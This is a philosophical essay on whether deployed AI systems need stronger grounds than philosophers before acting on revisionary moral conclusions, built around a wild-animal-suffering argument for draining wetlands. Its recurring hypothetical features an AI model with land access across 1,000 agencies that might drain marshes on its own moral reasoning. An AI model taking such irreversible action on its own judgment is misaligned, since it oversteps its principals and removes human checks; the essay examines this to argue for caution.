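# Should AI systems need stronger grounds than philosophers before acting on revisionary moral conclusions?

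## Revisionary moral conclusions and the threshold for accepting them

A revisionary moral conclusion is one that contradicts a moral judgment most people hold firmly. The claim that eating meat is seriously wrong is revisionary today, as the same claim about owning slaves was among slaveholding families in the American South before the Civil War. Moral philosophers reach such conclusions fairly often, and their profession expects them to publish them, however odd they sound. AI models can now work through the same arguments, and organisations let some of them carry out decisions as well. A deployed system, meaning an AI model that many people or organisations use at once, may need better grounds than a philosopher does before it adopts a revisionary conclusion, and better grounds for acting on one than for thinking it through or discussing it.

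### From accepted judgments to a conclusion almost nobody accepts

Many revisionary conclusions come from consistency arguments. The arguer takes a judgment the audience already accepts, finds a principle behind it, and applies that principle to a case the audience had never connected with that judgment. The conclusion is shocking even though each step leading to it looks ordinary.

*Consistent Vegetarianism and the Suffering of Wild Animals*, an essay from the 2015–16 round of the Oxford Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics, draws a revisionary conclusion from a judgment that some vegetarians already accept. It addresses consequentialists (people who judge acts by their results) who avoid meat because they think farmed animals' lives are so bad that it would be better for those animals not to come into existence. The essay argues that if a free-range cow's life is not worth living, a typical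 wild animal's life probably isn't either, because most species produce far more young than can survive. A lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a pigeon 150 chicks and a mouse 1,000 young, and most of these starve or fall to predators before they have had many pleasant experiences. Wild animals are also far more numerous. The essay cites estimates by the writer Brian Tomasik of 24 billion livestock, against at least 60 billion land birds, 100 billion land mammals and 10 trillion fish. It concludes that consistent vegetarians should make it a priority to reduce the number of wild animals, perhaps by sterilising them or by destroying crowded habitats such as rainforests, and that supporting the construction of large parking lots would be one simple way to help.

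A reader who accepts the claim about the cow seems committed to accepting the conclusion about the parking lots. The weakest step depends on the factual question of whether wild animals' lives are worth living, and the essay acknowledges that nobody knows the answer with any confidence.

Philosophers take the argument seriously. Their positions on intervening in nature range from complete prohibition to the deliberate destruction of habitats, according to the thesis *Wild animal suffering and human responsibility*. Tomasik (2016) takes the latter extreme in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, holding that people should in general encourage habitat loss. This view is not easily dismissed by appealing to ecological ignorance. The effects of many interventions are hard to foresee, but according to an objection that Fischer sets out in *Two Challenges to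 Johannsen on Habitat Destruction*, destroying habitat quite predictably means that fewer animals come into existence. Others accept the argument's starting point but reach much weaker conclusions. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves start from the common belief that suffering is bad in itself and derive a pro tanto obligation to reduce it in the wild (one that other reasons can outweigh), but they then argue that the problem is intractable. A reply from May 2026, *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable*, defends cautious intervention. Its proposals include vaccination against painful diseases and trials on islands or in fenced reserves, according to *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, a summary by the animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics.

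In a hypothetical case, an argument concludes that most wild animals live short, painful lives, so people ought to shrink the animals' habitats. A philosopher finds the argument sound and publishes it. An AI model that manages land for 1,000 agencies also finds it sound, and has the access needed to start draining wetlands. The philosopher and the model have the same premises and evidence, so if only the model ought to hold back, the reason must be something other than the argument itself.

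### Bullet-biting and Moorean resistance

People usually answer an argument by finding a false premise. With a good consistency argument, they often can't find one or can't agree on which premise is false, which leaves two responses. Bullet-biting means accepting a counterintuitive conclusion because the argument for it seems sound. Moorean resistance, named after the British philosopher G. E. Moore, means rejecting an argument because its conclusion is less credible than the denial of one of its premises.

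Logic alone does not settle which response is right. If an argument is valid, its premises and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true, but validity does not determine which of them to reject. The conclusion must be at least as probable as the premises all being true together. Suppose the wetland argument has five independent premises, each 90 percent likely. The chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so the conclusion must be at least 59 percent likely. Someone who is also 95 percent sure that the conclusion is false therefore has inconsistent probabilities. The bullet-biter resolves this by raising the probability of the conclusion, and the resister by lowering the joint probability of the premises to 5 percent or less. If the resister spreads the reduction equally, each premise falls from 90 percent to about 55 percent, even though the resister has found nothing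 wrong with any of them.

Moore made it look reasonable to reject an argument without saying which premise is false, though doing so looks like cheating. Sceptics argue that nobody can know that a world exists outside the mind. Moore (1939), in *Proof of an External World*, replied by holding up one hand and then the other, and concluding that external things exist. Moore admitted to having no proof that the hands were there and denied needing one: "I can know things, which I cannot prove." The reply depends on comparing degrees of certainty, which is easier to see in Moore's answer to Bertrand Russell, quoted at length by Fuqua (2021) in *Ethical Mooreanism*. Russell had doubted that Moore could know for certain that the object in view was a pencil. Moore counted four assumptions behind the doubt and, without saying which was false, reported being more certain that the object was a pencil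 than of any single assumption, let alone all four.

A person can reasonably do this without being dogmatic. McPherson (2014), in *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, gives the example of four friends who each calculate the share each person owes on a restaurant bill. Three of them, working separately, get $18.62, and the fourth gets $16.27. It is reasonable to believe the three without first finding the fourth friend's mistake.

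McPherson then constructs the same reply for people who eat meat. Its targets include Tom Regan's argument that any being that is the experiencing subject of a life has moral rights. They also include James Rachels's argument that causing suffering and death requires a strong reason, which the ordinary reasons for raising animals for meat do not supply. The meat-eater combines all of an opponent's premises into one claim, notices that it conflicts with an ordinary belief such as "it is not wrong to drink a glass of milk", and rejects the claim to keep the belief.

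McPherson thinks this fails, and the ground for thinking so comes from an earlier paper. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, proposed five rough indicators of how well the evidence supports a belief that someone wants to defend in Moore's way:

- how confident people are in it, compared with the revisionary claim;
- whether people with no training in philosophy side with it or with the revision;
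- how much else they would have to stop believing if they gave it up;
- whether giving it up would undermine basic ways of finding things out, such as observation and science;
- whether a credible debunking explanation exists, that is, an account of why the belief seems well supported which gives good reason to doubt that it is.

"I have hands" does very well on this list. The belief about milk has some support from confidence and consensus, but little from anything else. Its most serious problem is its vulnerability to debunking. People find it painful to think that they and those they love are doing something seriously wrong, so they tend to adjust their values to fit their habits, a tendency McPherson calls status quo rationalization. For example, a slave-owning family would have found slavery acceptable whether or not it was. In the earlier paper, McPherson called the vulnerability of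 moral judgments to debunking "perhaps the most profound problem" for Moorean replies in ethics.

Fuqua disputes the general verdict, on the ground that some moral beliefs, such as the belief that recreational genocide is wrong, are about as secure as the belief in one's own hands. But Fuqua also grants that McPherson's contrast holds for many other moral beliefs. The two positions are therefore closer than they look, and both leave Moorean resistance strong for a small core of moral beliefs and weaker for beliefs that happen to excuse what people do every day. (A more thoroughgoing opposition to Moore exists too, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*.)

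The wetland case seems a middling candidate for Moore's treatment. Most people would be very confident that nobody should drain a marsh to stop frogs and voles from being born, and hardly anyone outside philosophy and animal advocacy believes the opposite. Giving up that confidence would overturn a good part of conservation ethics but would not affect observation or science. The belief is less open to debunking than the one about milk, since few people depend on marshes for food, though a romantic picture of nature or a preference for the status quo could have produced it. A middling candidate may fall short, because McPherson requires the resister to have much better evidence than the arguer and holds that a reasonable person suspends judgment when the two sides are close.

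Suspending judgment does not settle what to do. McPherson tentatively suggests that, as a precaution, people have reason to avoid doing what they have strong, even if not decisive, reason to believe wrong. The case against meat might then "govern our behavior, even if it does not command our beliefs". This is fairly easy to accept with meat, because avoiding it is both the cautious course and the one the revisionary argument recommends. But in the wetland case, the revisionary argument recommends digging, which a cautious person would hesitate to do.

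### Reasoning, discussing and acting

A revision threshold is how strong the case for a revisionary conclusion must be before an agent adopts it for some purpose. The definition mentions a purpose because an agent can adopt a conclusion for one purpose and refuse to adopt it for another.

An agent adopts a conclusion in reasoning when it works through the premises and comes to treat the conclusion as probably right, or at least right enough to reason from. The philosopher does this at a desk, and the land-management model does it in the working it produces before it answers or acts, so no wetland has been drained yet.

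Discussion begins when the agent presents the conclusion to someone else. The philosopher's article is one example, and another would be a model telling an agency's staff that it finds a serious argument for draining the marsh persuasive. Other people may mistakenly believe the conclusion, but someone still has to decide before anything happens to the marsh.

Action here means carrying out the draining. Acting on a conclusion is justified when the probability that it is right exceeds the action threshold, which depends on how the harm of acting wrongly compares with the harm of wrongly failing to act.

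These standards need not be equal. The model might give the wetland argument a 60 percent chance of being right, explain that to all 1,000 agencies, and still be far from confident enough to justify opening a drain. *Consistent Vegetarianism and the Suffering of Wild Animals* takes a similar approach. It argues for a startling conclusion, then recommends more research as the best immediate step because so many of the relevant facts are unknown.

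Acting on a moral conclusion does not always require stronger grounds than believing it. McPherson's precautionary vegetarian gives up meat without being convinced that eating it is wrong, so the standard for acting here is lower than the standard for believing. Giving up meat is a small sacrifice and easy to reverse. A claim that deployed systems need stronger grounds for acting therefore has to rest on what the particular action would do and how bad it would be if the action were a mistake.

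### The argument for a higher threshold

The case for holding a deployed system to a stricter standard than a philosopher can be put in four steps:

1. A philosopher who publishes a mistaken revisionary conclusion risks little harm.
2. A deployed system that acts on the same mistaken conclusion would make errors that are large, correlated and hard to reverse.
3. The more harm an agent risks by adopting a mistaken conclusion, the stronger the case it needs before adopting it.
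4. So a deployed system needs a stronger case than a philosopher does before it adopts a revisionary conclusion, at least for action.

Correlated errors are mistakes that tend to occur together because the decisions share a cause, such as the same model. If 1,000 human land managers each read the philosopher's article, most would ignore it, a few might consider acting on it, and perhaps one would drain a marsh. If one model decides for all 1,000 agencies and makes a mistake, it may repeat that mistake at every agency in the same week. Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo, or that takes far more effort to undo than to avoid. If draining a wetland wipes out a species that lived nowhere else, refilling the wetland won't bring the species back.

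The argument is plausible but has a gap. Its opening steps compare a philosopher who publishes with a system that acts, so both the agent and the activity differ. A philosopher who hired an excavator to drain their own marsh would also be acting, and the point that publishing is fairly safe would no longer apply. Read strictly, the comparison might show only that anyone needs a better case for draining a wetland than for writing about one. A conclusion about AI in particular requires keeping the activity the same and changing only the agent, for example by comparing a philosopher's article with a model's conversations, or one landowner's excavator with a model that has access to 1,000 agencies' land. The difference between one marsh and 1,000 remains after that correction, but it is less obvious whether any other difference does.

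In the third step, "needs a stronger case" might mean that the system should be slower to believe the conclusion, or only that it should be slower to act on it. The closing words, "at least for action", fit either reading. The step also includes the harm of adopting a false conclusion but omits the harm of rejecting a true one. If the wetland argument is right, leaving the marshes alone would have victims too, a great many of them by the essay's figures.

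## What a philosopher risks by publishing a revisionary conclusion

The case for a higher threshold starts from the premise that a philosopher who publishes a mistaken revisionary conclusion risks little harm. David Hume made a similar point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40): "Generally speaking, the errors in religion are dangerous; those in philosophy only ridiculous." He reasoned that religious beliefs take hold of people and change how they live, while a false philosophical opinion usually remains cold speculation.

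*In What Sense are Errors in Philosophy 'Only Ridiculous'?* (2014) takes Hume's remark to mean that philosophical errors don't disturb us, either psychologically or in practical life. On the standard interpretation, they are harmless and we can dismiss them. The paper argues that for Hume they also do some good, because they help people recover from the mental instability that philosophical reflection causes.

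On either interpretation, the remark is about how an error affects the person who holds it. It doesn't address what happens when other people read the error and act on it. Hume also made an exception for the Cynics of ancient Greece, who he thought had reasoned their way into conduct as extravagant as any monk's.

In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes planned to discard every opinion open to doubt and rebuild from the foundations. To avoid ending up like the Cynics in the meantime, he adopted a provisional moral code. Its first maxim was to obey the laws and customs of his country and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions that sensible people acted on. Moderate opinions were easier to live by, and if they turned out to be wrong, he would have strayed less far than if he had chosen an extreme. He even counted as extreme any promise that gave up some of his freedom, because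 he might want to choose differently as his judgment improved.

Descartes would therefore suspend a belief over almost any doubt when doing philosophy, but hardly any argument could persuade him to depart from custom in daily life. This policy is only as good as the custom it preserves. Someone who followed it in a slaveholding society would have gone along with slavery despite doubting that it was right.

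### Defending a view without believing it

Philosophers today also argue for views they would not bet on. They disagree about most of the central questions in philosophy. A philosopher who has no reason to think the other side less able or less informed seems to have a reason to stop believing their own view. But philosophy would suffer if philosophers also stopped defending their views.

In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett proposes that philosophers reach their views by "insulated" reasoning. They weigh the arguments and objections but set aside the evidence of other philosophers' agreement or disagreement, much as a juror sets aside a video ruled inadmissible. Barnett's example is Pat, who finds the arguments for physicalism (the view that everything is physical) persuasive. The profession then swings towards dualism, which treats the mind as something more, but Pat finds the new arguments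 weak. Barnett thinks Pat should keep defending physicalism in print but should bet on dualism if forced to bet.

A group can benefit when its members stick to their own conclusions, even when someone more reliable disagrees. Barnett imagines a team of five answering a yes-or-no logic problem by majority vote. One player, Vi, is right 90 percent of the time, the other four are right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If everyone copies Vi, the team is right 90 percent of the time. If each player votes for the answer they worked out alone, the team is right about 93 percent of the time, even though a player who disagrees with Vi is probably voting for the wrong answer. Barnett does not think philosophers may set aside every kind of self-doubt. A philosopher who discovers a personal bias towards elegant theories should usually correct for it, since that makes the philosopher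 more accurate without pushing everyone towards the same position.

In a related account, *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, Goldberg thinks philosophers should not believe their own side of a disagreement that is widespread, long-standing and connected to many others. They can still regard their side as defensible, which at a minimum means thinking that the reasons favour it somewhat, but not enough for belief. Barnett objects that this standard is too strict. If there are three rival theories, someone might reasonably side with one they consider 40 percent likely, and someone in Pat's position might defend a view they consider less likely than its rival.

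On Goldberg's account, how much evidence a speaker needs depends on what speaker and listener both take the conversation to be for. A visitor who asks the way to the Empire State Building expects the person answering to know. Two philosophers arguing about ethics expect each other only to be able to support their claims and answer objections. If the listener must act on a claim, the evidence must be good enough to make acting on it reasonable. The lower standard is therefore safe as long as the audience knows that it applies, but a land manager who comes across a philosophy article may not know that.

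Philosophers also disagree about whether authors may hide their doubts. Alexandra Plakias argued in 2019 that they may. In one of Plakias's examples, an author answers some objections to a view, presents the paper as a defence of it, and never mentions finding the view implausible for other reasons. Plakias holds that the author's state of mind does not affect the merit of the argument, and that requiring belief would be unfair to junior philosophers whose views are unsettled. Will Fleisher accepts this for claims meant to promote debate, but not for claims that add to the evidence others rely on, such as survey results.

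Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don’t Believe*, replies that people usually have reasons for their doubts. If an author doubts every philosophical claim equally, readers lose little when the author doesn't mention those doubts. But an author who knows of a good objection and leaves it out is withholding evidence. Sarıhan imagines an eminent medical ethicist with a new argument and a deadline, who notices possible objections and deliberately avoids developing them. The argument has consequences for who gets scarce intensive-care beds, and the author's reputation may persuade the field before anyone replies.

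Basu, in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, adds that research depends on trust and that readers assume authors are sincere. Basu proposes that journals label papers by whether the author guarantees the central claims or is only contributing an argument. The critics seem to be right about concealed objections. Such labels would also help outsiders understand, as philosophers already do, that a published defence of a view is not always a recommendation to act on it.

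### From the article to the marsh

Suppose the philosopher's article recommending that people drain wetlands is mistaken. Before it can harm a marsh, someone at a land agency has to come across it, perhaps years later, and take it seriously. That person then has to persuade an ecologist, a director, a lawyer and whoever controls the budget. If each of these four has an independent one-in-five chance of accepting the bad argument, the chance that all four accept it is 0.2^4, or 0.16 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the risk falls with each extra person who has to agree, provided they judge independently. If the lawyer and the budget-holder simply trust the ecologist, only two separate judgments remain, and the chance rises to 4 percent.

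The delay gives other philosophers time to publish replies. The argument about wild animals has already drawn many replies, and an official who looked to them for instructions would find that they conflict. Barnett's insulated reasoning helps preserve such rival views, because it gives philosophers a reason not to drift towards whichever position is popular.

These protections sometimes fail. Crooked Timber's *Debating applied philosophy* (2012) reports a discussion among applied philosophers about whether to be pleased or worried when policymakers adopt their conclusions, since policymakers sometimes misunderstand a conclusion or consider it apart from the debate it belonged to. Published replies don't help if the official never sees them. Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, argues that combating the influence of bad philosophy, some of it written by academics, may be one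 of the most important things philosophers can do for public policy. This suggests that philosophical errors sometimes reach policy.

### Philosophy that reached the public

Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva's paper "After-birth abortion: why should the baby live?" quickly reached people outside its intended readership after the *Journal of Medical Ethics* put it online in February 2012. Many people defend abortion on the ground that a fetus is not yet a person. Giubilini and Minerva held that a newborn is not a person in the relevant sense either, and concluded that killing a newborn should be permissible in all the cases where abortion is.

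The general press picked up the paper within days, and the authors received death threats. They responded with an open letter, which Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle (2023) quote in *Truth and consequences*. "We are not policy makers, we are philosophers", they wrote. They said they had never meant to suggest that the practice should become legal, and had expected their readers to be bioethicists who already knew the arguments.

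Archard (2021) argues in *Philosophical Advice* that philosophers who publish practical moral recommendations are giving advice, and that they remain responsible for it even if they did not mean it as advice, were not writing for people who might act on it, or thought it would make no difference.

Archard may be right about responsibility, but this paper seems to have made little difference to policy. Critics published many replies, and no legislature took up the conclusion. The best-documented harm was done to the two authors by people the paper had outraged rather than persuaded.

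Publishing a conclusion may do some harm even if it persuades nobody. In *Risky Inquiry*, Basu discusses a keynote address in which the philosopher Richard Swinburne compared homosexuality to a disability. Basu argues that the address wronged gay and disabled people by treating their standing as an open question in front of their colleagues. If so, the wrong was complete once the audience had heard the talk, and no later committee could have prevented it. Basu's evidence that such debates do damage is mainly testimony, including that of a philosopher who left the profession after finding its debates about trans people too painful. The size of the harm is therefore hard to estimate, but publishing a revisionary conclusion about people carries some risk even if everyone rejects it.

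Basu also gives an example of philosophy reaching a court. Several briefs to the US Supreme Court in the case of Aimee Stephens, a trans woman whose employer had dismissed her, cited the work of Kathleen Stock, a philosopher critical of some claims about gender identity. A group of philosophy professors filed a brief on the other side. In 2020, the Court ruled for Stephens's side. A contested philosophical view had reached people with the power to act on it, but they also received opposing arguments, and the decision required a vote among nine judges.

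Peter Singer's influence on the treatment of animals is much larger. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argued that similar interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species, and that most factory farming and much animal experimentation are therefore wrong. Henry Spira, a New York schoolteacher who had taken a course with Singer, led protests in 1976 against experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History. The museum ended the experiments the following year. Spira then campaigned against cosmetics tests on rabbits' eyes, and in 1980 Revlon agreed to give $750,000 for research into alternatives.

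Arguments of this kind can also change what ordinary people buy. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested this at the University of California, Riverside, and published the results in 2020. Some students read and discussed an article by James Rachels against eating meat, while others discussed charitable giving. Before the classes, 52 percent of each group's larger campus food purchases contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 percent for students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 percent for the others. That is a noticeable effect for one class, though each student still decided what to buy. Whether Singer's influence on conduct counts as harm depends on whether he is right.

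Karl Marx is a harder case for Hume's remark. He wrote in 1845 that philosophers had only interpreted the world and that the point was to change it, though the line was published only after his death, as Archard (2025) notes in *The point is to change it*. Tsarist censors allowed a Russian translation of his *Capital* in 1872 because they thought few people would read it and fewer would understand it. In 1917, the Bolsheviks took power as Marx's followers. Under Stalin, their government forced peasants into collective farms in the name of building socialism, and the famine of 1932–33 killed millions.

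Marx's writings contributed to this along with a world war, the collapse of a monarchy, and leaders whose methods many other Marxists condemned. Uptake was slow for decades, but the usual protections disappeared once one party controlled the state. Opponents could not safely publish replies, the party suppressed rival views, and a handful of people could decide how millions would farm.

The first premise is therefore true of the typical philosophy article, which changes nothing outside the profession. It is less clearly true of philosophy articles on average, because a few works have had enormous effects, good and bad, and any average would depend mostly on them.

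### The same argument in a different job

The American philosopher Dan Brock found that an argument he thought was correct became riskier to make when he joined the staff of a presidential commission on medical ethics, which operated from 1978 to 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, many of the commissioners accepted the withdrawal of life support because they thought it let the patient die and did not amount to killing. Brock agreed that withdrawal was sometimes permissible but thought their reason was unsound. Pointing this out would have been the obvious thing to do in a seminar, but on the commission he worried that members who lost their reason might also give up the conclusion and recommend a policy that was worse for patients.

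Brock concluded that philosophers who make policy have to put consequences before truth, and that they should do such work only for short periods. Mitchell and colleagues think this exaggerates the conflict. They argue that dilemmas as sharp as Brock's are unusual, and that a policy process that rewards staff for manipulating the people they advise is a bad one, which philosophers should try to change. But they also hold that applied philosophers should care about the consequences of their philosophical practice. Both sides accept that work on a commission carries more risk than academic discussion, but they disagree about how to handle that risk.

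Barnett uses two invented cases to show how one person can properly hold to different standards. Holly is one of 50 doctors who both treat and research an illness. Forty-five of them think drug X works better, while Holly and four others favour drug Y. In past disagreements like this, the majority has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should prescribe X, because patients need the drug that is more likely to work. But she can sensibly research Y, because the group learns more if someone does.

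Gavin, an expert, thinks a proposed policy would do good. Most other experts expect it to do harm, and Gavin has usually been wrong when in the minority. Gavin should still argue for the policy as a member of an advisory committee, since colleagues can correct any mistake and might learn something, but should veto it as a governor with the power to enact it alone.

Gavin has the same evidence and abilities in both roles, but the roles differ in whether anyone else has to agree before the policy takes effect. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in a passage that Basu quotes. The press should be free to circulate the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker may deserve punishment for delivering it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, where the mob can act before anyone has time to reply.

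The same reasoning applies to AI models. If a model submits the article on wetlands to a journal, it faces the same referees and critics as a philosopher, and the same officials still have to agree before anyone digs a drain. Its mistake would carry about the same low risk. A philosopher who becomes environment minister and can order the digging no longer has that protection, and needs much better grounds than the article required. The model that manages land for 1,000 agencies is in the minister's position. A model that only discusses the argument with millions of people is harder to classify, since it gives no orders but has a far larger audience than any journal.

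Even the AI author keeps the protection only if the people who judge its article do so independently. If the ecologist, the director, the lawyer and the budget-holder all ask the model that wrote the article whether the argument is sound, and accept its answer, their four judgments amount to one. If the model has a one-in-five chance of endorsing its own mistake, the chance that the bad argument gets through is 20 percent, compared with 0.16 percent for four independent judges who each have that same error rate.

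## Whether higher stakes change what to believe or only what to do

Simple arithmetic supports a stricter standard for acting on a conclusion when a mistake would do more harm. Whether believing the conclusion also requires a stricter standard depends on a theory of knowledge that philosophers still dispute.

### The action threshold

Suppose the conclusion of the wetland argument has probability p of being right. If it is right, draining a marsh does an amount of good B, compared with leaving the marsh alone. If it is wrong, draining does an amount of harm H. On average, draining gains pB and loses (1 − p)H, so it is worth doing only when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Collecting the terms in p gives the action threshold:

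p > H/(H + B)

With H = 20 and B = 10, the threshold is 20/30, or about 0.67. If a model gives the conclusion a 60 percent chance of being right, draining the marsh has an expected gain of 6 and an expected loss of 8, so the model should leave the marsh alone. At 70 percent, the expected gain is 7 and the expected loss is 6, so it should drain. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so H = 2 and B = 1 give the same threshold. If a rare frog lives in the marsh, H might rise to 90, which would raise the threshold to 0.9.

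The formula also explains how McPherson's precautionary vegetarian can reasonably give up meat while still in doubt. If giving it up loses 1 unit of value when it is needless and gains 9 when it is right, the threshold is only 0.1.

The formula requires H and B to be on the same scale, but people who disagree about wild animals also disagree about what counts as harm to a marsh. It also treats the choice as now or never, and being able to wait can change the answer.

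Raising H raises the threshold but does not change p. Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, give the example of a large bet on a die coming up six. The offer of the bet does not make a six less likely, or a one or a two more likely. Similarly, a rare frog in the marsh is no evidence about whether a typical vole's life is worth living.

Some moral conclusions are already about what to do. The discovery of the frog hardly affects the probability of a claim about animals, such as "Most wild animals' lives are so bad that fewer of them would be better." But it can make "People ought to drain this marsh" less likely to be true, because that claim depends on everything that draining would do. If p is the probability of the claim about what people ought to do, the frog is counted twice, by lowering p and by raising H. It is safer to let p be the probability of the claim about animals'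 lives and to count the frog only in H and B.

### Hannah's paycheck

Pragmatic encroachment is the view that what a person knows, or is justified in believing, can depend on how much is at stake for them as well as on their evidence. Jason Stanley defended a version of it in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), using a pair of cases adapted from Keith DeRose.

Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday, planning to deposit their paychecks, when they see long lines at the bank. Hannah found it open on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version of the case, they have no bills due, and Hannah says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow, so they can come back then. In the other, a bill is coming due and their account is nearly empty. Sarah points out that banks change their hours, and Hannah admits she doesn't know that the bank will be open. Her evidence is the same in both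 versions, and the bank will in fact be open in both. Stanley thinks she is right both times, which means that higher stakes can keep her from knowing something she would otherwise know.

DeRose had explained the cases differently, arguing that the word "know" expresses a more demanding standard when more is at stake. Hannah can therefore truthfully say "I know" when the stakes are low and "I don't know" when they are high. On this account, the stakes change what her sentence means but don't affect whether she has knowledge in any one sense of the word.

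On Stanley's reading, a person who has checked more can know less than someone who has hardly checked at all, simply because more depends on the answer for them. Fantl and McGrath admit that this is "hard to swallow".

Ordinary people mostly don't seem to share Stanley's intuition either. When 241 students in California read versions of the story, most agreed that Hannah knew even when the stakes were high, though less strongly than when they were low. Participants in a later experiment in China answered questions about both knowledge and checking. The share who thought the character knew was about the same at low stakes (76 percent) and high stakes (78 percent), but the share who thought the character needed to check first rose from 53 to 73 percent. In some other experiments, people did demand more checking at high stakes before they would say a character knew, though they may have taken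 the question to be about what the character should do.

### From knowledge to action

Fantl and McGrath defend pragmatic encroachment without relying on such intuitions. Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, tell a similar story about a stranger's casual remark that a train stops at Foxboro, and concede that reactions to it are not strong enough to settle the matter. Their later argument in *Pragmatic Encroachment* rests on three general premises:

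1. A person can know something without being certain of it.
2. If the stakes are high enough, a person's uncertainty about a relevant fact can make a difference to what they are justified in doing.
3. A person who knows that one option will have the best outcome of all those available is justified in taking it.

When Hannah has no bill due, she knows that the bank will be open on Saturday, even though she isn't certain of it, as the first premise allows. Suppose that stakes make no difference to knowledge, so that she still knows this when a bill is due. She also knows that if the bank will be open, coming back on Saturday is best, because she avoids the line. So she knows that coming back on Saturday is best, and by the third premise she is justified in driving home. But because she isn't certain that the bank will be open and a bounced payment would be serious, she ought to go in and check,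 as the second premise allows. She can't be justified in driving home if she ought to go in, so the supposition must be false, and stakes do make a difference to knowledge.

Rejecting the first premise would mean that people know very little. The second premise is hard to deny. Fantl and McGrath believe they know that it is Tuesday, but they would not bet on it if winning paid a euro and losing ended the world.

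The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Fantl and McGrath support it by pointing out that people use the same facts to decide what to believe and what to do. Someone wondering whether to cross a frozen pond tries to find out whether the ice is thick enough so that they can decide, and it would be odd for them to then ignore the answer. People also don't weigh "the ice will hold me" against "the ice might not hold me" the way they weigh the taste of ice cream against its effect on their health. Once they take the risk seriously, they stop treating the ice's strength as settled.

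People also defend their actions by citing what they know. Fantl and McGrath, in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, describe someone who drives past the grocer's without stopping for yams on the night before Thanksgiving and explains, "I know we have them at home". The remark would be a poor defence if knowing about the yams didn't make it reasonable to drive past.

On this view, only the stakes of acting on a belief affect whether it is justified, which makes the view less strange than it may sound. Fantl and McGrath imagine a person who will suffer great pain unless they stop believing that George W. Bush is president. The person has a good reason to get rid of the belief, but their evidence for it is unchanged and they remain justified in holding it. Similarly, if a company punished its model for reaching an unpopular conclusion, the punishment would not make the conclusion less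 justified.

Stanley goes further than Fantl and McGrath. He holds that a person's evidence is everything they know, and that whatever they know has probability 1 for them. If higher stakes take away knowledge, then they also take away evidence and lower the probability of what was known. Fantl and McGrath reject this because of examples like the die. They think Hannah's evidence is as strong as before but is no longer enough for knowledge.

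### The reply that stakes bear only on action

Opponents can agree about what Hannah should do and still deny that her knowledge has changed. Suppose she is 98 percent sure that the bank will be open, and missing the payment would be 99 times as bad for her as avoiding the line would be good. She should drive home only if she is at least 99 percent sure, so she should go in. This calculation uses only a probability and the values of two outcomes, so it doesn't depend on whether Hannah knows that the bank will be open.

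If people can know things that are 98 percent likely, the third premise looks false, since Hannah can know that driving home is best and still be wrong to risk it. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, attacks the link between knowledge and action with a case of this kind. A surgeon who saw a patient that morning checks the notes before removing a kidney, and a student asks whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. It sounds natural for a nurse to reply that of course the surgeon knows, but should check anyway, given how serious a mistake would be.

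Still, it sounds odd for Hannah to say "I know that driving home is best, but I'd better go in." Fantl and McGrath quote an explanation from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, that saying "I know" gives other people one's word. When a lot is at stake, a person should be careful about giving their word, even if they do know. Fantl and McGrath also discuss Richard Foley, who separates rational belief, which aims only at accuracy, from responsible belief, which also takes account of a person's other goals. On Foley's account, only the standard for responsible belief rises with the importance of the question. Fantl and McGrath think Lehrer's explanation fails, partly because people cite knowledge so readily when the stakes are high.

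Another defence accepts that stakes can affect what people believe, but holds that their evidence alone determines how justified those beliefs are. According to *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief*, a person believes a claim outright only if they are confident enough to be willing to act on it in the circumstances, so higher stakes can stop them from believing it outright.

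The reply seems stronger, mainly because of the surgeon example and because the formula explains Hannah's caution without mentioning knowledge. But the disagreement affects AI less than one might expect. Suppose a philosopher and the land-management model have the same evidence and both put the wetland conclusion at 98 percent. The philosopher is deciding whether to write an article, and the model is deciding whether to drain a marsh, where the threshold is 99 percent. On Fantl and McGrath's view, a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true. The philosopher could therefore know that the conclusion is right while the model did not. That would be remarkable, but the difference would come from the decisions they face, so a philosopher who owned the marsh and had to decide whether to drain it would lack the knowledge too.

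Cases like this must also be rare, because hardly any revisionary conclusion is close to 98 percent likely. If a conclusion is only 60 percent likely, all of these views imply that neither the philosopher nor the model knows it is right.

Defenders of encroachment also have to specify which stakes count. Baumann (2024) distinguishes event-stakes, knowledge-stakes and action-stakes in *What's A(t) Stake?*. If the wetland conclusion is right, a vast number of animals may be suffering, even if little depends on whether one philosopher writes an article. If the importance of the subject were enough to raise the standard for knowledge, philosophers would need extraordinary evidence to know anything about an important moral question, even when they weren't acting on the answer.

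### Accepting a hypothesis

Philosophers of science had a version of this dispute half a century earlier. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgments even when they are only doing science. They accept and reject hypotheses, and because no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". A scientist should want far better evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they pick a significance level. Testing at the 5 percent level means being willing to reject a true hypothesis one time in twenty, and whether that rate is tolerable depends on the consequences of the mistake.

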